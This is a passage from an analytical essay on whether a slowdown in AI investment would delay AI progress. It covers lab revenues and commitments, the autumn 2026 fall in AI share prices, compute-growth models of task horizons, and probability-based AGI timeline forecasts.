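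In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also said that Anthropic's revenue went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and then to $9–10 billion in 2025. Those figures appear to be annualized rates at the end of each year. Anthropic booked $386 million in revenue in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Both series grow about tenfold, but a company that planned its payments around the higher one would have less than half the money it expected.

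Anthropic has not made the bet that Amodei warned against. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It had almost $132 billion in reserve at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November. The danger lies in later years, when the remaining payments would come to about $92 billion a year if spread evenly over nine years. Anthropic could afford that if its revenue grew by half, but would struggle if customers left for a cheaper model.

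The bankruptcy argument applies mainly to specialised companies. A hyperscaler can cover a bad year's losses with its other profits, and if a specialised company fails, someone else can buy its chips and buildings cheaply. The argument therefore does not show that funding for the whole field would end. However, the risk of bankruptcy can delay AI even if no one loses confidence in it. If every careful developer buys less computing than its forecasts would justify, progress will be slower than it could have been, and this caution would be sensible even if the forecasts turned out to be right.

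### What customers get for their money

AI revenue will keep growing only if more customers pay for AI or existing ones spend more. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). At half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years for half of American businesses to use AI.

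Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, far faster than the number of businesses using AI, so most of its growth probably came from users who switched to Anthropic or spent more. By the end of September, more than 1,900 of its customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. The Census figure counts every business equally, whatever its size, so it can stay low while spending rises sharply. But revenue that depends on heavy use by relatively few companies, much of it for programming, is more exposed if those companies cut back.

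McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A firm that reports no effect might be gaining from AI without being able to identify the gain in its accounts, might still be reorganising its work, as factories did for decades after they adopted electricity, or might be paying for something that does not help much. The survey cannot distinguish these cases, but agents improved a lot over the year and the share still did not rise, which is a bad sign for sellers who expect profits to persuade the remaining 63 percent.

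Amodei says large companies adopt AI slowly because they need approval from their lawyers and security staff, have to change old software, and must train their employees. He told Patel that these companies still adopt Anthropic's coding tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology. Patel was sceptical, and suggested that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that a model cannot do the work. He argued that an AI system should be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee because it can read the company's files in minutes. The results of the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests give his objection some support, since businesses have good reason to hesitate over systems whose work they would often have to reject.

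Consumers are a less certain source of growth. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. Advertising may bring in money from the rest, and OpenAI says its advertising sales have reached $3 billion a year. That is encouraging for a business that began in February, but $3 billion would cover less than a month of the company's recent operating losses.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

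Between early October and mid-November, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 27 percent. Alphabet's shares lost about 12 percent on 29 October, their worst day on record, after the company reported negative cash flow. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, attributed the autumn sell-off to fears that AI was earning less than investors had hoped and that companies would respond by investing less, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

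In early November Jefferies wrote that the AI spending cycle "may have peaked", or had at least begun a correction. Bank of America's November survey covered 169 investors, who managed $461 billion between them. Infostart reports that 52 percent expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Fund managers with more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those with fewer by 37 percentage points in October and 12 points in November, the steepest monthly drop since 2006.

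The 52 percent figure is weaker evidence of a coming collapse than it seems, because the question was whether at least one company would cut spending. An investor who gave each of four companies an independent 17 percent chance of cutting would put the chance of at least one cut at 53 percent. Fund managers also have no special knowledge of the companies' plans. In October, Alphabet had said it would spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, Microsoft had said its spending would accelerate, and Meta had raised the lower end of its forecast.

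The Swiss bank UBS raised its forecasts despite the fall. It expects AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. It thinks delays to some projects and mergers among neoclouds are more likely than a broad collapse. UBS's total covers more companies than the $1.04 trillion consensus. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for about 80 percent of UBS's total. If that share holds, they will spend $1.12 trillion in 2027, which is close to the consensus. Jefferies doubts that the companies will spend as much as the consensus predicts. Even UBS expects spending growth to fall from 40 percent in 2027 to 7 percent in 2028.

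UBS also listed developments that would change its view, including a marked slowdown in the laboratories' revenue, weaker use of cloud capacity, and worse financial conditions. The first has happened at one large laboratory, OpenAI, whose sales were flat in October and November. Both banks sell services to investors and to companies that raise money, so they have a financial interest in what they forecast.

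The market moved both up and down after the survey. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever and began trading on 19 November. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors. The shares opened well above their $83 offer price, fell below it the next week, and were back above $100 on 30 November. That day, The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reported a second day of recovery across the market.

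AI shares fell again on 4 December after the news that OpenAI had missed its target. CoreWeave lost 12 percent and Nvidia almost 8 percent (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Nvidia was also likely to miss a quarterly filing deadline while regulators examined its accounting. Anthropic's shares rose 4 percent that day, which suggests that investors were choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning all of them.

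OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. At the lower valuation, it would give up only about 1.6 percent of the company. That valuation is still generous for a business that loses so much money, but it helps OpenAI only if enough investors accept it.

Share prices had also fallen sharply and recovered several times earlier in 2026, so another fall is poor evidence that a long decline has begun. A lasting decline would matter more for companies that need to sell shares or borrow soon. It might also partly correct itself. Jefferies estimates that AI investment supplied about two-thirds of US economic growth in the year to September, and expects that a sharp cut in that investment could lead the Federal Reserve to lower interest rates. Cheaper borrowing would help the surviving companies, but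 a weaker economy would leave their customers with less to spend.

### Funders who can wait

Alphabet could keep building even if outsiders refused to lend it money. Its operations bring in about $170 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and it planned to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026. It could fund those projects itself if it cut spending to about 15 percent below the middle of that range and returned no money to shareholders. If outside funding collapsed, cash-rich companies could therefore limit the damage to a modest cut in their own spending, or at least keep the growth of recent years from fully reversing.

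However, AI may damage the businesses that supply the cash. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. Alphabet attributed much of the slowdown in search advertising to people using its AI Mode, a chatbot version of search that so far carries few advertisements. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet also has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching beyond 2031, which limits how quickly it could cut its spending.

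Who controls a company also affects how long it can wait for its investment to pay off. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects most of its directors, so impatient shareholders can only sell their shares, not force the company to change course. Lenders and suppliers have more power because the company has to pay them regardless of what its founders believe about the future.

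Some suppliers are also investors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. Amazon, which has Anthropic as an important cloud customer, has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing. Unlike ordinary investors, these companies have a reason to keep a laboratory in business because it spends much of its money on their products. But they would struggle to do so in a general downturn, when their other AI customers would also be buying less.

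Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft filing listed $111 billion of commitments to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's. If Google counts its contract in full, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of the $561 billion that Google Cloud's customers have promised to spend. The companies depend on one another so closely that a failure at one large laboratory would weaken those best placed to rescue the others.

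Competition gives companies another reason to keep investing. Alphabet's investors worry that it will overspend, and also that it will fall behind if it spends too little. But the fear of falling behind can disappear quickly if the leading companies all conclude that human-level AI is further away than they thought, because none of them would then lose much by slowing down.

Governments can wait longest for a return on AI, because they do not need a profit. In the 1980s, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project led several of them to fund AI, and rivalry between the United States and China could do the same now. Jefferies, however, describes Chinese companies as more interested in cheap computing and workable products than in human-level AI. If that is right and American officials believe it, they have less reason to fund a race to build it first.

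The sums are also much larger than in the 1980s. The hyperscalers' forecast spending for 2027 is roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year, and no government is likely to take over that bill. A large government could afford to support a single laboratory, though, if it considered the work vital to national security. Anthropic's computing, for example, cost nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Government money could therefore keep the leading research going through a crash, but on a much smaller scale than during the boom, and only if legislators acted before the researchers had left.

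## How long a funding slowdown would delay AI

Losing investors would slow AI developers but not stop them, because they would still have their chips, trained models and paying customers. How much progress slowed would depend on how closely gains in AI's abilities follow growth in computing power.

### Why horizons might follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a simple model of this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a system's time horizon, Y, depends on the effective compute described earlier, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the system's algorithms, A. In symbols, Y = F(AC), where F can be any smooth function.

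Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, and experiments also take compute. If A is the quality of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments, A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Extra experiments help more when λ is larger, and a larger β makes new ideas harder to find more quickly as algorithms get better. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. When E grows steadily, this ratio stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A's growth settles at that pace within months while compute grows as quickly as it has.

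Suppose also that training and experiments each take a fixed share of all research compute. The equations then combine into one:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and compute grew at steady rates, which is possible in this model only if γ is constant. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. The rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of threefold yearly growth gives about 1.7-fold yearly growth, not 1.5-fold.

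Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, roughly half the growth in horizons comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest comes from better algorithms that more experiments made possible.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This delays a one-month horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success the delay is seven years, because the 80 percent horizon is shorter when the slowdown starts and more of its growth has to happen at the slower rate. A one-week horizon at 50 percent success is delayed by only two years, because less of the growth needed to reach it comes after the slowdown starts.

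### A worked example

Suppose compute grows threefold a year, horizons double every four months, and the best system has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. A horizon of one month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is then 3.4 doublings away. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, its growth rate falls to 37 percent of what it was (ln 1.5/ln 3), and the doubling time lengthens from four months to about 11.

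| Yearly growth of compute | Time for horizons to double | Time to go from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2.5-fold | 4.8 months | 16 months |
| 2-fold | 6.3 months | 21 months |
| 1.5-fold | 10.8 months | 37 months |
| 1.4-fold | 13.1 months | 44 months |

The fall to 1.5-fold growth thus causes a delay of nearly two years. The bottom row shows roughly what would happen if developers' yearly spending on compute stopped rising and the amount they could use grew only because computing became cheaper.

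Requiring higher reliability makes the delay longer. By the ratios mentioned earlier, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success might have a horizon of between one and a half and five hours at 80 percent. That horizon would have to double five to seven times to reach 167 hours, and the same slowdown would delay this by about three to four years.

The table also assumes that growth never recovers. If compute stopped growing for two years and then resumed tripling, every later milestone would be delayed by at most two years. The delay would be shorter if developers found better algorithms in the meantime or bought chips faster than before.

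### How good the model is

To test the link between training compute and horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size, and so in training compute (C), but use nearly the same algorithms (A). Under the theoretical model, the logarithm of the horizon must rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95 percent after correcting for differences in how efficiently the models used compute.

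The straight line fits well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the data come from only two model families, and the Qwen horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The trend also flattens somewhat at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for a curve, the fit improved to 97 percent and the projected delays grew. The delay in reaching the one-week horizon, for example, rose from two years to seven.

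The test holds algorithms fixed, so it also provides no evidence on half of the model, the claim that algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments. That claim rests on the model's theory and on the steady growth of both compute and horizons up to 2025. But any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, and the number of researchers was growing too, with OpenAI's staff increasing about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small, and a company short of money would probably hire fewer people as well.

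The model fits events since 2024 less well. Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with horizons doubling about every seven months. Horizons have since grown faster. METR's table of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. If the old relation still held, a four-month doubling time would require compute to grow about eightfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, which would give a horizon doubling time of about six months.

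Research compute may have grown faster than the total, but probably not twice as fast. More likely, a change of method contributed. During this period developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which could have raised horizons by more than the added compute did. The model treats algorithmic progress as a smooth result of compute, so it cannot account for a jump of this kind. Another such jump could partly offset a funding slowdown, but nobody can plan when it will happen.

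OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. They relied on an article headed *OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem*, but OpenAI's commitments now total about $750 billion. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a company projection of $121 billion for 2028. Growing from $50 billion to $121 billion in two years means multiplying spending by about 1.56 each year. If the compute a dollar buys also improves by 30 percent a year, OpenAI's compute would double each year after 2026, compared with nearly fourfold growth in 2026. Under the model, horizons would then grow at about half their 2026 rate.

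If OpenAI instead spent about $190 billion in 2028, an even share of its commitments, its compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, and horizons would grow at about two-thirds of their 2026 rate. The larger plans bring some milestones forward because OpenAI gets more compute before growth slows. But growth still slows under these plans, and OpenAI may not be able to afford them.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

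Compute growth could slow even if investors stay confident, because bigger projects take longer. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025), Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and wait to see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next one, so longer projects delay each further increase.

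Lead time usually means the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. Edelman and Ho count until a developer releases a model that used the new capacity. They estimate how it rises with the size of the investment:

| A laboratory's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
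| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

In autumn 2025, OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. Edelman and Ho conclude that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

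Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, which is necessary to reach 2035. They estimate that each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, and going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. The last data centre would therefore take 1.8 years longer to build than the first, and adding only that delay gives about 2032. The most natural way to calculate the accumulated delay is to stretch each year's growth by all the lead time added so far. The first 2.2-fold step takes a year and adds about four months to the lead time, so the next takes 16 months, the one after that 20, and so on. Over 5.3 steps, the extra waiting comes to between four and five years.

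The delay is sensitive to how many months each tenfold increase adds. Later in the same post, while discussing how they might be wrong, Edelman and Ho refer to their estimate as eight months per tenfold increase and call four months plausible. The trillion-dollar cluster would be about three years late at eight months per increase and about a year and a half late at four.

The estimated delay depends even more on whether investors wait for one data centre to be finished before ordering the next. If they order the next while the last is still being built, each project is late only by its own extra lead time, and simply adding that time gives about the right delay. In 2026 investors mostly did not wait. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders had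 supplied or promised nearly all of the money by August 2026, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. OpenAI's planned spending also tripled in a year, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho assumed.

Lead times had not slowed the leading laboratories by 2026, but they might matter more after a crash. Investors who had lost money on unneeded data centres would have good reason to demand results from one round before paying for the next, and each round would by then take two years or more.

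### When spending can no longer rise

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) considers what would happen if funding stopped growing. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and, by his estimate, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs keep rising at that pace, a 2028 system will cost $140 billion, which he finds just about plausible, and a 2030 system $770 billion. He doubts that anyone could pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then.

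On his figures, the compute in such a system has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4-fold of this. If budgets levelled off, only the 1.4-fold growth would remain. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. That increase might also achieve less, because developers would have run out of new text to train on. He estimates that a 2028 model of an efficient modern design could use 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), several times as many as the largest public collection of web pages contains.

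One reader of the essay thought the slowdown would be milder, because chipmakers could cut their profit margins when demand weakened and factories would keep expanding. Compute might then still grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a system, so removing them entirely would be a one-time saving of less than three years. Either way, progress that depended on scale would be much slower in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

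The leading laboratories can for now grow faster than the world's total AI compute, because other users still have most of the chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is a fifth, and they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. Josh You thinks this would be possible only if AI were greatly speeding up economic growth.

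Epoch AI found in October 2026 that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips had already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are too weak to rule out chance, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Spending on compute by the two leading companies has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

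The same room for growth would protect the leaders in a downturn. Suppose the world's AI compute grew only 1.5-fold a year because weaker companies had stopped buying. If the leaders increased their share of it by a third each year, partly by renting chips those companies no longer wanted, their compute would still double each year. In the worked example, they would reach a one-month horizon in 21 months instead of 37. The leaders would be protected only if they had money when others did not, so a crash that ruined OpenAI would have a different effect from one that ruined its smaller rivals.

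### What is already on order

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that AI shares could crash, and guessed that a halving of their price might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years. One reader thought a crash would harm AI more than the dot-com crash harmed the internet, because AI progress depends on investment that keeps growing exponentially. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but pointed out that share prices can fall without investment falling much. For example, Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value during 2022, but sales of AI chips surged the next year.

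Todd also argued that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in compute. If companies cut capital expenditure today, builders would still finish the data centres under construction, and the effects might not appear for a couple of years. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. The reader found this persuasive. Todd admitted that his case had weakened since he first made it, because companies now borrow more to pay for data centres and spend far more relative to their revenue.

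If buyers froze their spending on AI chips at its current level, the total computing power of those chips would still grow. Each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year, so a stock that had been tripling annually would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, if nobody retired old chips. On the proportional model, the horizon in the worked example would then take 28 months instead of 14 to reach 167 hours. If existing orders kept the stock tripling for one more year before the freeze took hold, the delay would be only about a month.

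A slowdown would delay more distant milestones longer. AI would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, nearly four years late with an immediate freeze and about a year and a half late with the extra year of deliveries. A fall in spending would cause a longer delay than a freeze, especially once the older chips wore out.

Progress may also lag behind compute because, as another reader of Nesov's essay argued, developers take time to learn how to use much larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he did not expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. If laboratories stopped adding compute and staff altogether, he guessed that the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. These are guesses, but they suggest that a one-year bust could pass before it had much effect on new models.

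Contracts also provide some protection against a slowdown, since lenders who have signed them cannot withdraw just because AI shares have fallen. Most of the debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips is owed by separate companies, which Epoch AI describes as borrowing against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips alone, which they release in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of this against default. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute, but its evidence comes from a period when lenders were enthusiastic. Even then, they charged 8.5 percent on the debt Broadcom did not guarantee and 5.75 percent on most of the rest, so they were not treating Anthropic as a safe borrower.

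### Shortages of chips and power

For most of 2026, developers could not get all the compute they wanted. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record capital expenditure did not buy enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of it pays for future capacity. By May, an hour on an AI chip cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

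The shortages have several causes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a single unit, limited AI chip production in 2025. Processor factories were not the bottleneck. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more. Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state.

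Large data centres also come online in bursts. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, but Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A forecaster who saw no new record for a year could easily mistake the gap between two large projects for the start of a funding bust.

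The delays from these shortages and from a funding slowdown partly overlap. If factories can supply enough chips for 2.5-fold growth and buyers have the money for threefold growth, funding can fall somewhat before buyers get less compute. Until then, the drop only shortens the queue for chips and lowers prices. If funding falls further, money becomes the limit and the shortage disappears.

A two-year fall in funding could hold down compute for longer than two years. Chipmakers and power companies would probably cancel expansion plans during the bust because they would expect fewer orders. When investors came back, developers would have to wait for new factories, which Edelman and Ho estimate take four to five years.

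### Better algorithms without more compute

All these delay estimates would be too long if algorithms kept improving at their old pace on the same chips. In the worked example, compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold, and algorithmic progress is assumed to slow in proportion. If algorithmic progress didn't slow, horizons would double about every six months, and the one-month horizon would take 20 months to reach, a delay of six months instead of almost two years.

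Some evidence suggests that developers can get more out of their chips. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But running a model more efficiently doesn't in itself make it more capable. It helps research only to the extent that it frees chips for experiments, and a company short of cash may prefer to sell the extra capacity to customers.

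A more radical possibility is software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress no longer depends on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and say that their model holds only until it does. In the version of their model that includes researchers, if compute growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the old rate. No company could hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI researchers that fast.

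Whether they would help depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that it cannot. Economists often describe production with the formula Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour. Like the elasticity σ in the weak-links argument, ρ is higher when compute and labour can more easily replace each other. When ρ is below zero, compute is a weak link, and for a fixed K, Y has a ceiling however much L grows. If α is one half and K is 1, that ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ).

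A study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at zero there is no limit. Forethought considers the manufacturing figure much too pessimistic for AI research. AI researchers, unlike manufacturers, can often run a smaller, cheaper version of their work to find out what will happen. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments on the same chips. The manufacturing evidence concerns changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to equipment, so it is a weak guide to changes of a thousandfold or more.

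Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs show whether a method will work at full scale, and that nobody can run more of those without more compute. Forethought answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good argument against the claim that the number of large experiments strictly limits progress. It is weaker evidence that progress could speed up many times over, since total compute for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

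Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. A much smaller rise would be enough to offset a funding slowdown. Even if software progress could reach only six times its present speed, it could make up for the lost compute growth for a while, until new ideas became too hard to find.

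Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the amount OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, valued at public prices, about doubled each month. This measures how much the researchers use the agents, not how much faster they make discoveries. In the tests described earlier, agents could do the engineering for a research project but could not produce a paper that experts would accept. Horizons started to grow faster than compute in 2024, but AI agents are unlikely to have caused this because they were then too weak to do much research.

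The effect of a funding bust would therefore depend heavily on its timing. If it came while AI still needed several more generations of larger models to do research well, it would also delay the faster progress that might have made up for the lost funding. After that point, laboratories could keep making progress with the chips they had. But the AI systems doing the research would run on the same chips as their experiments, so a laboratory with little money would have to choose between running more of these systems and running more experiments.

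## What forecasts say when they count obstacles and funding

Calculations of a funding slowdown estimate how much time AI developers would lose if money ran short. A forecaster also has to judge how likely a shortage is, and whether robots, chips or some hard task will delay human-level AI even without one, but few forecasters do this explicitly.

### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour and that companies have deployed at scale. They divided its arrival into ten steps, estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities together.

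| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
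| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Funding hardly affects the result. A severe depression would reduce investment, but removing that risk from the forecast raises the total probability only from 0.40 to 0.42 percent. Funding also affects the supply of chips and power, since factories must be paid for. The total rises to 0.67 percent without the need for robots and to 2.5 percent without the price limit.

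When a forecast multiplies many probabilities together, small doubts about each step greatly lower the result. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each have a 35 percent chance of all succeeding. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were twice as doubtful as they should have been about every step, so that 60 percent should be 80 and 90 should be 95, the corrected estimate would be 12 percent, thirty times their figure.

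Each probability in the forecast was meant to take the earlier successes into account, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success if it is fast and a 20 percent chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 55 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances gives about 5 percent. But the actual chance that all five succeed is about 30 percent, because each success makes it more likely that progress is fast. If the first step succeeds, the second has a 77 percent chance, and the chance keeps rising with each further success.

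A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suspected double counting. The paper's 60 percent probability for algorithms seemed to allow already for the many ways complicated projects go wrong, yet the paper multiplied it by further factors for such failures. On chips and power, the reply there was that an AGI cannot help build the factories that must exist before anyone can train it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for help from its predecessors, such as narrower AI or human-level AI too expensive for general use. The logic is sound, but how much those predecessors would help is still a guess.

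Several of the steps are also unnecessary for human-level AI, which does not have to be cheap or exist in enormous numbers. Without the price limit and the growth in chips and power, the probabilities of the remaining steps multiply to 5.4 percent. A system that learned slowly could also qualify, because its developers could train it once and copy it. Dropping the requirement for fast learning as well gives 14 percent. These numbers are rough because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the remaining probabilities assuming AI was already cheap.

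Most of the evidence since 2023 bears on the price and production steps. Claude Fable 5's maximum cost per acceptable project on the Remote Labor Index is about $950, or about $33 per hour of human work. That is not far above the $25 limit, but the model fails most of the projects. Spending on chips and data centres has grown very quickly, though a supply large enough to replace most human labour is still far off. There has been less progress on robots.

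No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were short, but this record raises the forecast only slightly. The last five steps together had a 38 percent chance of success over twenty years. If the risk is constant, three and a half years without a derailment raise that chance to 45 percent for the remaining years, and the total from 0.40 to 0.47 percent.

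Even a perfect estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2043 would not show how long a delay would last. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in 2045 and one who expects it in 2145 could both put that chance at under 1 percent.

### Dates that assume nothing gets in the way

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the earliest dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a date from each forecaster for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

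| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

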